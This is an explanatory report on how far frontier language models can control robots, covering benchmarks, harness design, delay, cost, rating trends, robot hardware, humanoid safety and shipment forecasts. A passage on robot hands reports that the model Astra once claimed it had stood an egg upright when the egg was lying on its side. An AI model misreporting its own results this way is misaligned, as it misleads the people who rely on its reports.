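On simple tasks, the robot model hindered Astra because it hadn't trained on them and often proposed bad movements. On harder tasks, the two models together did best. The robot model supplied most of the motion, and Astra generated or corrected only about 14% of the steps in the two-armed tasks and 12% in the tasks for hands. Many of its corrections came after a missed grasp or a dropped object. A frontier model can therefore make a dexterous robot much more reliable without being dexterous itself.

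The two-armed results probably exaggerate the benefit of adding Astra, since the Galbot team chose most of the tasks because π0.5 had done badly on them. The 16% is also an adjusted figure from published results, while the team ran the other two conditions itself. Galbot develops robot models, so it has an interest in finding that they are still needed. But not all the scores support that conclusion, as Astra did better alone on both tasks that involved sorting objects into categories, scoring 100 instead of 71 on one of them.

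OpenAI seems to be betting on general-purpose models. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that in November the company broke up the robotics team it had announced less than six months earlier and moved the researchers to other teams. OpenAI may no longer think robots need a separate research programme. It may also be trying to save money, because it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter and is preparing for a possible stock market listing.

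The MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake argues for specialized robot models on the grounds that companies with robots on factory floors collect data about those sites that a general dataset can't reproduce (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*). This is a good reason to expect these models to survive in established factory jobs. It applies less to a household robot on its first day in a new home, when it has no data about the place.

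### The same model, with better software around it

A model can score poorly on a robotics benchmark because of the harness. Wang and colleagues started with the official harness for RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated two-arm tasks, and changed it piece by piece while keeping the same model. RoboDojo gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, so its scores are higher than success rates.

| Change, each added to the ones above | Score out of 100 |
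|---|---|
| Official harness | 29.7 |
| Astra keeps every picture from the attempt, not just the last two observations | 34.7 |
| Each movement stops after at most 0.8 seconds so that Astra can look again | 38.0 |
| The harness reports what the grippers sense | 39.8 |
| Astra gets an estimated depth for each part of the picture | 42.4 |
| Astra can run code to calculate positions, with no limit on its number of decisions | 50.3 |

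Stopping movements early helped partly because the planning software sometimes swung the arm wildly. The official harness did not show Astra these swings until they were over.

Depth information reduced the number of times the gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16 across 42 attempts. This is surprising, because another model estimated the depth from ordinary pictures and was often wrong by tens of centimetres. Perhaps the estimates still helped by showing which object was nearer. In Anthropic's July tests, depth maps made almost no difference to how well models controlled an arm, so Astra may be better at using them.

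Astra's score stayed almost the same when it had more time to reason, saw a demonstration, or built up a library of its own skills from earlier attempts.

The final harness raised the success rate from about 23% to 43%, a 2.6-fold increase in the odds. Some of that gain may not appear in other tests, because Wang and colleagues used the same 111 attempts to choose among designs and to score the winner. They probably kept a few changes that helped only by chance. The 23% figure also comes from a larger set of attempts. But an improvement of roughly this size within about two months of Astra's release suggests that early tests underestimated the model. It also means that robots can improve between model releases as engineers learn to use the existing model.

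The remaining failures were mostly specific to one task, such as a plan that didn't suit the arm's reach or an object that slipped out of the gripper. A general improvement to the harness won't fix many of them at once. Engineers could correct them one by one for a factory robot that does the same job all day, but not for every chore in every home.

### A humanoid at the piano

By November the newest language models could control a whole humanoid body in simulation, with very uneven results. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) followed the company's October test on physical robot arms. It gave models control of a simulated Unitree G1, which has 29 joints and three-fingered hands, for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised each task five times, keeping only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with a different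 room, lighting and layout.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every attempt.

GPT-6.2 Astra achieved 40 of its 61 successes on the four easiest tasks and succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. Results were among the worst on the chores people most want a robot to do. Together, the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and they put no laundry in the washing machine.

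The household robot can play the piano but not load a washing machine, probably because piano keys stay on fixed tracks, as abacus beads do, while a shirt changes shape every time the robot touches it. A model that finds the positions of keys or beads during practice can write code that reaches them again. The conveyor result is more surprising, since Astra had so much trouble with Robocurve's puzzle piece in September. GPT-6.2 Astra is a newer model, but it also had practice runs, and the simulated part may have been easier to fit.

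Astra also had trouble controlling a robot hand's fingers. The Galbot team found that closing all the fingers at once could push the object away, and that a weak two-finger grip often left it poorly supported. Astra's assessment of the result could also be wrong. In one attempt, it reported that it had stood an egg upright when the egg was lying on its side. In a home, a robot that wrongly reports that it has finished can be worse than one that asks for help.

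### Nearly three hours to walk for 30 seconds

Language models are still far too slow to balance a robot. In one of Galbot's simulated walking tests, 30 seconds of movement took 250 calls to Astra, averaging about 40 seconds each. The simulator held the robot still during these calls, which took two hours and 46 minutes in total. A real robot would have fallen long before the second command. 机器之心 describes an attempt to have Astra control a walking quadruped at 50 commands a second, which lasted five seconds.

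The fastest responses in Anthropic's study were 200 to 400 times too slow to control legs, so response speed would have to double eight or nine times to close the gap. Doing that by the end of 2029 would require a doubling about every four months from the start of 2027.

A frontier model can direct a robot while a fast controller on the robot handles balance and movement. *ATLAS* (2026) does this with Claude Opus 5.5 and a real Unitree G1. The system learns each skill from a written instruction and one video of a person. The robot has carried a box, picked up trash on its way to a sofa, and written "Atlas" on a whiteboard.

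The same division of labour reduces the number of pauses. Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) describes a system for tasks that require memory, such as finding an object after something has covered it. Astra chooses the next goal, π0.5 carries it out, and a small third model checks whether the robot has finished. The system succeeded 79% of the time, about 35 percentage points above the best published result that didn't use privileged information. It called Astra fewer than four times per attempt, although an attempt still took about 81 seconds.

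If a robot arm is on a fixed base, a pause between movements is often only an annoyance, but it is serious when something is slipping, rolling or pouring, or when a child reaches into the robot's workspace. Delay can also make robots less precise, because it limits how often they can stop to look. In Wang and colleagues' tests, stopping to look after every 0.8 seconds of movement raised the score on precision tasks from 9 to 25. But each look requires another call to the model, so the more often a robot in a real kitchen looks, the longer it takes to finish the job.

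Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra would not "just take over everything" in robotics, partly because of delay. Astra is also much too large to run on a robot, so the robot would need a smaller model of its own in case the connection failed.

### Five dollars to move one object

Cost is at least as large an obstacle as delay for routine work. *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) reports that each of Robocurve's runs cost $0.94 with Astra and $2.12 with Claude Fable 5.1. Toloka paid about $5 for each attempt to put one object in a container. If a worker who earns $20 an hour needs six seconds to do that, the labour costs about three cents. Toloka's cost per attempt would have to fall about 150-fold to match that, even excluding the cost of the robot.

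Most of the cost comes from repetition, because a harness that keeps the full history resends it with every decision, and the model processes all the earlier pictures again. In Galbot's two-armed tests, direct control used about 23 million tokens per attempt. Adding the robot model cut this to about 12 million and nearly doubled the success rate, so robot models may be worth keeping for the savings alone.

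Better performance can also cost more. Wang and colleagues' best harness cost at least $12.53 per attempt, compared with $3.76 for the version that only kept the full history. Including failed attempts, each completed task cost roughly $29 with the best harness and $14 with the simpler one. These prices could be acceptable for handling rare failures in a warehouse or laboratory, where a remote worker might otherwise have to step in, but they are too high for a nightly chore like unloading a dishwasher.

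### When the simulator doesn't pause

Most of the figures for Astra come from simulations, which are useful for comparing models. Nvidia found that its RoboLab benchmark ranks robot models in much the same order as RoboArena, a contest on real robots. But the success rates can still be very different, so a 75% success rate in RoboLab doesn't mean 75% on a real table. Nvidia's comparison also covered robot models from before Astra. A simulator that pauses while the model computes may overstate the performance of a slow language model more than that of a fast robot model.

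The best evidence from real robots is a test by XDOF, a company that builds infrastructure for robotics. Its Ember-0 benchmark has 16 tasks for two robot arms, with 30 attempts at each, and people label the failed grasps and collisions. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in 41.2% two months later. The newer model was the first to tie a knot in a rope and the first to spread out a T-shirt, a task earlier models had failed in all 143 valid attempts.

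The odds of success nearly tripled between XDOF's two tests. Wang and colleagues raised the odds almost as much on RoboDojo by improving only the harness. If XDOF changed its harness between tests, much of its gain could therefore have come from the harness rather than the model.

The real robots had the same weaknesses as the simulated ones. Models usually did well at simple grasping and placing, but much worse with tools, soft objects and complicated contact. XDOF expects models to reach the top of its benchmark soon. That would show only that they can do 16 known tasks at a laboratory workstation, whereas a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would face many more.

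## Is robot performance now growing exponentially?

XDOF tested two OpenAI models about two months apart, and an exponential will fit any two points. Playground's Robot Intelligence Index goes back to October 2024, so it is the most direct evidence on whether robot performance has a steady doubling time. In November 2026, Playground reported that the doubling time had fallen from about five months to about five weeks. Playground offers to evaluate developers' models, so it benefits from interest in robot benchmarks, but it published enough numbers for others to check the claim.

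### What a rating measures

The index combines public results from several robot benchmarks, including RoboDojo-RC, which uses real robots, into one rating for each policy. The ratings work as they do in chess. If one policy's rating is d points higher than another's, its odds of outscoring the other on the same benchmark are:

odds = 10^(d/400)

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and 800 points means 100 to 1. Doubling the odds takes 400 × log₁₀(2), or about 120 points. If the top rating rises by the same number of points every month, the odds are growing exponentially.

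Playground compares each new leader with π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024. π0 has a rating of about 1,250 and GPT-6.2 Astra has 2,051, which puts the odds at about 100 to 1 in Astra's favor.

Those odds are less impressive than they sound because π0 is a weak opponent. On three groups of simulated tasks in NVIDIA's RoboLab benchmark, it succeeded 6.4%, 1.9% and 0.5% of the time. If each contest is a single task that each policy passes or fails, and ties don't count, a policy with 100-to-1 odds of beating π0 would succeed at 87% of the tasks in the first group, 66% in the second and 33% in the third.

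Such a large lead is also hard to measure. A policy with odds of 50 to 1 wins 98% of its contests with π0, and one with odds of 104 to 1 wins 99%. The second policy's odds are about twice as high, but it wins only about one more contest in a hundred. The ratings of the newest models therefore depend mostly on contests with stronger rivals, and on the assumption that beating those rivals implies a predictable advantage over π0.

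### Eight days in November

Playground's figures imply that the leader's odds against π0 have not had a constant doubling time.

| Period | Growth in the leader's odds | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to August 2025 | almost 5-fold | about 4.5 months |
| August 2025 to August 2026 | 2.4-fold | about 9.5 months |
| Early September to early November 2026 | 1.2-fold | about 7 months |
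| Eight days in November 2026 | 5-fold | about 3.5 days |

In August 2026 the leader's odds were roughly 11 to 1. GPT-6 Astra raised them to about 17 to 1 when it came out on September 3. Several more models took the lead over the next nine weeks but raised the odds only to about 20 to 1. Then Claude Fable 5.2 reached 50 to 1 and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 104 to 1. In eight days, these two models added 281 of the 317 points that separate GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra.

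Playground fitted its five-week doubling time to data from September 1 to November 23. That period starts two days before one big jump and ends six days after another, which makes growth look about as fast as possible. If the data had ended on November 8, the doubling time would have been about three months, even with GPT-6 Astra's jump included.

Progress does seem to have sped up, though, because the leader's odds rose far more in the three months to November than in the whole previous year. A measure that doesn't depend on π0 also rose faster. The share of tasks that the best policy completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in three months. In odds, that is a 1.6-fold rise followed by a 2.3-fold rise. On precision tasks, Playground found no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, and then a 21-fold rise in the leader's odds.

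The acceleration is probably real, but the five-week figure describes one very large jump. A line fitted to occasional jumps slopes upward even if there is no steady growth between them, and twelve weeks is too short to tell how often jumps will occur.

### From beating a rival to finishing a task

The best language model finishes about one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC. Playground projects that within a year it would finish about nine in ten if the pace of improvement since September continued, or about one in four at the slower pace measured over two years.

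These projections are more cautious than the ratings suggest. Going from 10% to 90% success raises the odds from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase, whereas a quantity that doubles every five weeks grows about 1,350-fold in a year.

| Pace | One year's growth in the odds of outscoring a rival | Projected success on the hardest tasks | Growth in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every five weeks | about 1,350-fold | 10% to 90% | 81-fold |
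| Doubling every five months | about 5.3-fold | 10% to 25% | 3-fold |

Both projections imply nearly the same conversion:

growth in odds of success ≈ (growth in odds of outscoring a rival)^0.6

Under this formula, each doubling of the odds of beating a rival multiplies the odds of finishing a task by about 1.5. The odds of finishing a task would double roughly every eight weeks at the fast pace and every seven or eight months at the slow one.

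Discounting the ratings like this makes sense because benchmarks usually compare averages over many attempts, so a modest advantage wins most comparisons. Suppose one policy succeeds 30% of the time, another succeeds 20% of the time, and each makes 50 attempts. The better policy's odds of success are only 1.7 times as high, but its odds of getting the higher total are roughly eight to one. If every contest were a single pass-or-fail task, the odds of success would grow as fast as the odds of winning, and the fast pace would take the model from 10% to more than 99% in a year.

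The discount might still be too small. A single conversion for all the tasks assumes that a better model improves on all of them together, but robots' abilities are much more uneven than that. In Artificial Analysis' humanoid test, every model walked to its goal every time, but none finished the laundry. If a robot's success rate is one in ten because it always does one task and never does the other nine, getting better at that one task won't raise its average. A robot also can't reach a success rate of nine in ten if its gripper makes more than a tenth of the tasks impossible.

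Even at this slow pace, the best model would finish roughly three-quarters of these tasks by the end of 2029 if the odds of success kept tripling every year.

### $115 for one success

The best language model takes about 30 minutes and $115 in model fees for each RoboDojo-RC task it completes. Most of that time and money goes to failed attempts, because only one attempt in ten succeeds. A single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $11.50 on average.

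That is how Playground projects three minutes and $12 per completed task. In that projection, the savings come "purely by failing less", without any attempt becoming faster or cheaper. At a 90% success rate, a completed task costs slightly more than a single attempt, whereas at 25% it would cost about $46.

Higher success rates can't lower costs much further, because even a robot that never fails needs one attempt per task. A person who earns $20 an hour costs $1 for three minutes of work, so the robot would cost about 12 times as much even if the person were just as slow. To close that gap, AI companies would have to lower their prices or engineers would have to use the model less.

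Prices could fall quickly, which would make the $12 projection too high. But success rates may rise partly because models do more work on each attempt. According to 虎嗅, research by the Chinese company SenseTime and others found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded more often when it could take many more steps. Playground found that the most capable systems cost the most. A model that succeeded nine times in ten by looking and thinking more often would probably cost more than $12 per task.

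### Better at robots than at code

Playground thinks AI companies caused the acceleration by training their models specifically to use robots. To test this, it compared the models' robot ratings with their scores on 13 coding benchmarks. Language models in the index control robots by writing code, so models that code better should also control robots better.

The two rankings of 21 language models mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical rankings). Playground then fitted a trend to the 13 models released before October and checked how far the newer ones were from it.

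| Model | Robot rating above what its coding scores predict |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 382 points |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, rated on only one robot benchmark | 237 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 190 points |

Without these extra points, GPT-6.2 Astra would be rated about 1,670 and Fable 5.2 about 1,730, both below the early November leader's rating of about 1,770. So better coding can't explain any of November's rise in the top rating.

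The result does not depend much on which coding benchmark Playground uses. GPT-6.2 Astra is about 400 to 550 points above the trend on every benchmark that includes it, while earlier models are typically within 90 to 160 points of it. General ability doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-6.2 Astra was still 362 points above the trend when Playground also accounted for scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index.

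From Google's Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, the average coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose only 70 points. From OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the coding percentile rose only from 79 to 86, but the robot rating rose 317 points. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have done something to improve robot performance that Google had not.

That could well be training on robots, but the comparison doesn't prove it. If AI companies had improved vision for some other purpose, such as computer use, that alone could have raised robot ratings well above the coding trend. A model can write excellent software without judging distances well, and Anthropic's July tests suggested that the main weakness of earlier models was judging where things were. Playground concedes that public results can't yet identify the cause.

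The known facts about the companies don't settle this. 虎嗅 reports that OpenAI rebuilt a humanoid laboratory in San Francisco in early 2025 and collected a lot of data there, which fits Playground's explanation. But the same article says that the Anthropic researchers who test Claude on robots think robot control comes with general ability and needs no special training. The article came out before Fable 5.2, so Anthropic may have changed its approach since.

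### Are the models just good at the tests?

Another possibility is that companies have tuned their models to the benchmarks. This used to be rare in robotics because few people cared who was winning. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a post on the itcanthink blog, describes how that changed at RoboArena, where volunteers compare pairs of policies on real robots. Some teams volunteered to assess policies but often didn't finish their assigned evaluations. RoboArena now marks models with few results.

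New tests are the best check because nobody can have tuned a model to them in advance. Artificial Analysis published its humanoid test two days after Playground's article. The top three of the nine models tested were GPT-6.2 Astra with 71.0 points, Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 53.7. Playground had found the same three models far above the coding trend. This is good evidence that their extra skill extends beyond the benchmarks in the index, although all three are among the newest models and would probably have done well anyway.

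The models did much worse on a second new test, Robots' Last Exam, released on November 28. It has ten scenarios based on real jobs, such as making milk tea, making coffee and working as a cashier. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 both scored zero on manipulation, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). This shows that the models are far from doing such jobs, but it doesn't measure how fast they are improving. A model whose success rate at making coffee rises tenfold, from one in 10,000 attempts to one in 1,000, can still score zero.

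### What other leaderboards show

Few robot leaderboards have a long enough record to check Playground's trend. *RoboArena* (2025) gives some of the reasons. Fair tests on real robots require the same layouts and lighting every time, and even robots of the same model differ slightly.

Before language models took the lead, the leaderboards showed little sign of rapid growth. In June 2026, Spirit AI became the first Chinese company to top RoboArena (Feng, 2026, *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking*). But the itcanthink post reported that no model dominated every leaderboard and that older models stayed competitive much longer than in language AI. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 was still second on RoboLab. This is hard to reconcile with a frontier that was doubling every few weeks, but it fits Playground's finding that dedicated robot models are on the slower trend.

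Scores on RoboDojo's simulated leaderboard suggest that progress in robot performance may have sped up. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark in July with results for 30 policies. The benchmark scores generalisation, memory, precision, long tasks and open-ended instructions separately, and a non-profit foundation runs the leaderboard without commercial funding. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* raised the best score for a dedicated model from 13.07 to 20.07. By September 10, DM0.5 had reached 24.90, with a success rate of 19.34%.

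On December 1, 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026) reported that a dedicated model from the Chinese startup Manifold AI ranked first with a success rate of 36.05%, ahead of entries from OpenAI, Nvidia and Physical Intelligence. From DM0.5 to Manifold's model, the odds of success rose about 2.4-fold in less than 12 weeks, which is a doubling every nine or ten weeks. If 36.05 is instead the leaderboard's partial-credit score, the increase is about 1.7-fold, which is still a doubling in less than four months. Both rates are much faster than Playground's slower trend, which implies a doubling every seven or eight months.

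This makes it less likely that language models explain all of the progress, but RoboDojo is a young benchmark. Scores often rise quickly in the first months, while developers learn what a test requires and fix the easiest problems. Manifold's lead also depends on counting only the official rankings, since Wang and colleagues had already raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate to about 43% on RoboDojo's tasks with a better harness.

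The detailed RoboDojo results show why an average can rise suddenly when a new kind of model arrives. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) compares the success rates of DM0.5 and GPT-6 Astra in September.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31% | 2% |
| New scenes and objects | 31% | 11% |
| Memory | 39% | 47% |
| Long tasks | 8% | 20% |
| Precision | 4% | 17% |
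| Average | 22% | 19% |

GPT-6 Astra took first place mainly because it could follow unfamiliar instructions and cope with new scenes, but it was clearly worse at the other three types of task. A similar pattern appeared in October on RoboColiseum, another simulated test. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four language models scored far above dedicated models on following instructions and understanding space. All four lost to a dedicated model, Paimon, on general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring.

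Some of the jump in the index could therefore be a one-time gain from models that already understood language and scenes. Once a robot understands a request like "put away the thing you drink from," further gains have to come from precision and complicated movement, which have improved more slowly for most of the past two years. Playground's 21-fold rise on precision tasks is the best evidence that language models have started to improve in these areas too.

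### One jump or a steeper line?

There is a good argument that the faster trend could last. The index tracks only the top-ranked policy, so it did not reflect any progress language models made while they ranked near the bottom. On RoboDojo, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% of its attempts and would have ranked 33rd. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% and ranked first, and its odds of success were 33 times as high. If language models have been improving at robot control much faster than dedicated models, the index would have sped up when they took the lead and would keep rising at their faster rate.

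But the figures for language models could also come from a few one-time gains, such as better spatial judgment followed by the first serious training on robots. The first round of training usually fixes the easiest mistakes. Companies could still get more from later rounds by giving models more practice, as they did with reinforcement learning for code, and they seem motivated to do so. Robocurve, the startup that tested Astra with blocks and puzzle pieces, says in its Y Combinator profile that frontier labs are aiming for general-purpose robotics by 2028, though it sells robot evaluations and so has a reason to emphasise this.

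Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a one-time jump and faster progress afterward. The same could easily happen in robotics, with a doubling time between five weeks and five months. That seems more likely than a full year of five-week doublings, which would require a jump as large as November's about every 12 weeks.

Results from the next few months should make it fairly clear which trend is holding. By mid-February 2027, 12 weeks after Playground's article, the top rating would be about 2,340 on the five-week trend and about 2,120 on the five-month trend. Success on the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks would be about 23% on the five-week trend and 12 or 13% on the five-month trend. Chance could easily hide that difference in 20 attempts, but a few hundred attempts would be enough to show it.

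## Can robot bodies, factories and safety keep pace?

Playground's index measures how well software controls a robot. Even perfect software would depend on the robot's hands, motors and battery, and manufacturers would still have to build the robot.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, METR's Ajeya Cotra suspects that humanoids are not yet useful mainly because they have bad brains. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars and robots, puts more weight on their bodies, which he thinks are also a long way from matching a human body's dexterity, durability and low running costs.

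### Put a person at the controls

If a skilled person can do a job by operating a robot remotely, the robot's body is good enough for that job and it lacks only a good policy. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that even superintelligent AI would run into hard limits in today's hardware. A reader used similar reasoning to reply that people learn to use an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in hours, so a very capable AI should do at least as well.

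Any chore a robot learned from teleoperated demonstrations passes this test, because a person has already done it with that robot's body. The table applies the test more widely.

| Possible limit | Can a skilled operator do the job with current hardware? | What has to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Grippers, for chores such as folding laundry | Usually | Policy |
| Strength of robot hands | Not with heavy objects | Body |
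| Touch sensors | Not when the fingers have to work out of sight | Body |
| Motors and gears | Often, but slowly | Both |
| Battery life | Only for short jobs | Body |
| Wear and repair | For a while | Body |
| Price | Yes, but the operator adds to the cost | Both |
| Safety near people | Not with a heavy robot on two legs | Mostly body |

The test can be too harsh because an operator who watches through cameras usually can't feel what the robot is touching, so the controls may have caused a failure. Brooks describes a partial solution built by researchers at MIT. Their device holds a robot hand parallel to the operator's own, about 10 cm away, and lets the operator feel forces at the joints.

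The test can also be too lenient, because a robot that does a job once may not be able to do it all day at a reasonable price.

### Weak hands and worn-out elbows

An average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand. NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can carry 9 kg, and the Shadow hand, a well-known five-fingered research model, can carry 4 kg, according to figures quoted in Inference Magazine. Unitree makes a hand with 94 touch sensors, while a human hand has about 180 times as many touch receptors.

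As an example of what touch makes possible, Brooks describes reaching into a pocket of his bag that he can't see into, recognising the objects by feel, and pulling out the one he wants. Neither a skilled operator nor a frontier model could do this through a hand that has no sense of touch. A reader objected that a woman born without a sense of touch manages everyday tasks and holds down a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk, and that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires.

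Motors work poorly when they are small enough to fit in a finger. They produce little turning force for their weight, so most robot joints need gearboxes, which add weight and wear out. Britain's research agency ARIA is funding several alternatives, including soft artificial muscles and a motor that uses magnets in place of gears, as well as an electronic skin that senses pressure, stretching and temperature. AI can help choose materials and designs, but someone still has to build the part and test whether it survives a month of heavy use.

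Brooks wrote in January 2026 that humanoids' batteries lasted minutes, not hours, and that the robots couldn't recharge themselves. A robot that works for 90 minutes and then charges for 90 is available half the time, so a business would need two for each position. Better software could let it plug itself in, but would do much less to extend how long it runs on a charge. A robot that stays in one place can avoid the problem by running on mains power.

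Durability has a large effect on cost. One of Brooks's Sawyer robots, an arm on a fixed base, had run for 35,236 hours, or nearly 17 years of 40-hour weeks, when an Oregon factory shut it down in late 2025. At a Beijing conference in August 2026, a sales representative for the startup Robotera said its parcel-sorting robots could run continuously for 900 to 1,000 hours (up to about six weeks) and were 85% as effective as a person, according to The Straits Times' *China's robot makers at Beijing show seek mass adoption* (2026).

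Making a robot last longer can save more money than making it smarter. A robot that costs $20,000, the price of 1X's Neo, and wears out after 1,000 hours costs $20 per hour of work, before electricity and repairs. If it lasts as long as the Sawyer did, it costs 57 cents an hour.

Robots may not need hands as good as ours. Lee thinks cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs. That would take a lot of redesigning, but factories already do it for the robots they have.

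### Why a walking robot is dangerous

A person's tendons store energy at each step and return it at the next, so walking takes little effort. Most humanoids are stiff and use powerful motors to stay upright. When the robot starts to tip, the motors put a lot of energy into the legs, which the feet release by pushing against the ground. If the robot falls anyway, its legs are free to swing, and anything in their way "gets a really solid whack of metal", as Brooks puts it.

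People who have stood beside a small humanoid may underestimate the danger of a big one. Doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions multiplies its volume and mass by 2³, or 8. Brooks concludes that the motors need at least eight times the energy to keep it balanced. If it falls, it lands with 16 times the energy, because it is eight times heavier and falls twice as far. A 70 kg robot with its centre of mass 90 cm above the floor releases about 600 joules when it topples, roughly as much as a bowling ball dropped from a third-floor window.

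Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. He expects regulators won't certify such robots to share space with people until somebody invents a safer way to walk on two legs.

The usual safety rules fit these robots badly. Industrial robots must have a red emergency button that cuts power to the motors, but cutting power to a balancing robot can make it fall on whoever pressed the button. Brooks's former company had a similar problem with robot arms that could drop on people. It designed a circuit that used the current from the unpowered motors as a brake, which stops an arm from falling quickly. But a robot with locked legs can still tip over.

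A commenter who appeared to work for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, replied to Brooks in 2025 that work was under way to extend industrial safety standards to humanoids. Until that work is finished, companies can keep humanoids in work cells, which separate robots from people and which regulators already accept. The commenter gave 24 months, or late 2027, as a conservative estimate for when a robot could safely leave its cell in an industrial setting. Brooks, who was once too close to a Digit when it fell over, told readers not to expect this soon.

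Better control software can make humanoids fall less often, but the remaining falls could still hurt people. If a million humanoids each worked 2,000 hours a year, fell once every 1,000 hours, and hit somebody in 1% of falls, they would hit 20,000 people a year. Software that cut falls by 90% would reduce that to 2,000, which would probably still be too many for a consumer product.

One way around the problem is to use wheels. Robotera's parcel sorter is a humanoid torso on a wheeled base, and Brooks expects most "humanoids" to have wheels eventually. Another is to make robots lighter, as several companies are doing, but these robots can't carry much. Safety is therefore the biggest obstacle in elderly care, where a robot has to be strong enough to support a person's weight and safe enough to touch them.

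### How many humanoids are there?

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares several estimates, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives the highest.

| Who counted | Which robots | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | Worldwide | 19,100 |
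| Counterpoint Research | Worldwide | more than 22,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (China) | Chinese makers only | more than 30,000 |
| China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | China only | more than 40,000 |

The two highest counts come from Chinese industry groups, which benefit from making the industry look big. Some of the gap may also come from different definitions, such as whether a torso on wheels counts as a humanoid.

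The growth rate is more certain than the total. Smart Analytics Global's count rose from about 5,100 in the first half of 2025, doubling about every six months, and Counterpoint's count grew at nearly the same rate. Growth this fast surprised analysts. In January, Morgan Stanley forecast that China would ship 14,000 humanoids in 2026, then raised its forecast to 28,000, and in June to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026).

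Two Chinese companies dominate the market. AgiBot shipped about 8,400 of the 19,100 humanoid robots and Unitree about 5,900, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

How all these robots are used is less clear. TechNode reports that more than 70% went to industrial and commercial uses, up from about 50% a year earlier. But Georg Stieler, an analyst who advises industrial companies in China, told Reuters that 50 to 70% of the humanoids made in 2026 could end up in "data factories", where people use them to record training data. Both could be right, since robots in data factories may count as commercial use. If Stieler is right and manufacturers make 40,000 humanoids this year, only 12,000 to 20,000 will be available for other work.

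This makes demand fragile. Companies buy robots for data factories because they expect robot models to need the data. If frontier models can control robots with very little robot data, better AI could wipe out much of the current market for humanoids before it creates a new one. Fortune (2026) reports that robot makers in China have thousands of orders from government and private businesses, but that some experts think demand already lags behind production capacity.

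Humanoids are also a tiny share of all robots. Factories worldwide use several million industrial robots, and Amazon alone has more than a million robotic units, equal to more than 25 years of humanoid production at 40,000 a year. But the total number of robots grows much more slowly. According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), its most recent doubling took six years, which is about 12% growth a year.

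### Five doublings to a million

Going from 40,000 humanoids a year to one million is a 25-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings. If the number doubled every year, it would reach 80,000 in 2027, then 160,000, 320,000, 640,000, and 1.28 million in 2031. That date depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Output doubles every | Output in 2029 | First year above one million |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months, roughly the latest pace | 2.6 million | 2029 |
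| 12 months | 320,000 | 2031 |
| 15 months, implied by Morgan Stanley's forecast | about 210,000 | 2032 |
| 26 months, the growth rate of Falcon 9 launches | about 105,000 | about 2036 |

The 15-month figure comes from Morgan Stanley's forecast that China will ship 446,000 humanoids in 2030, as China Money Network reports in *Morgan Stanley Raises China Humanoid Robot Shipment Forecast Amid Accelerated Adoption* (2026). Analysts therefore expect growth to slow a lot, though Morgan Stanley has repeatedly raised its forecasts, so this one could also be too low.

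Some company forecasts will come true only if the fastest growth in the table continues. Brooks mentions a chief executive who said humanoids would be in 10% of US households by 2030, or roughly 13 million robots. If production doubled every six months from 40,000 in 2026, manufacturers would make a total of about 13.6 million by the end of 2030. That would be just enough if nearly all of them went to American homes and none broke. If production doubled every year instead, the total would be about 1.2 million.

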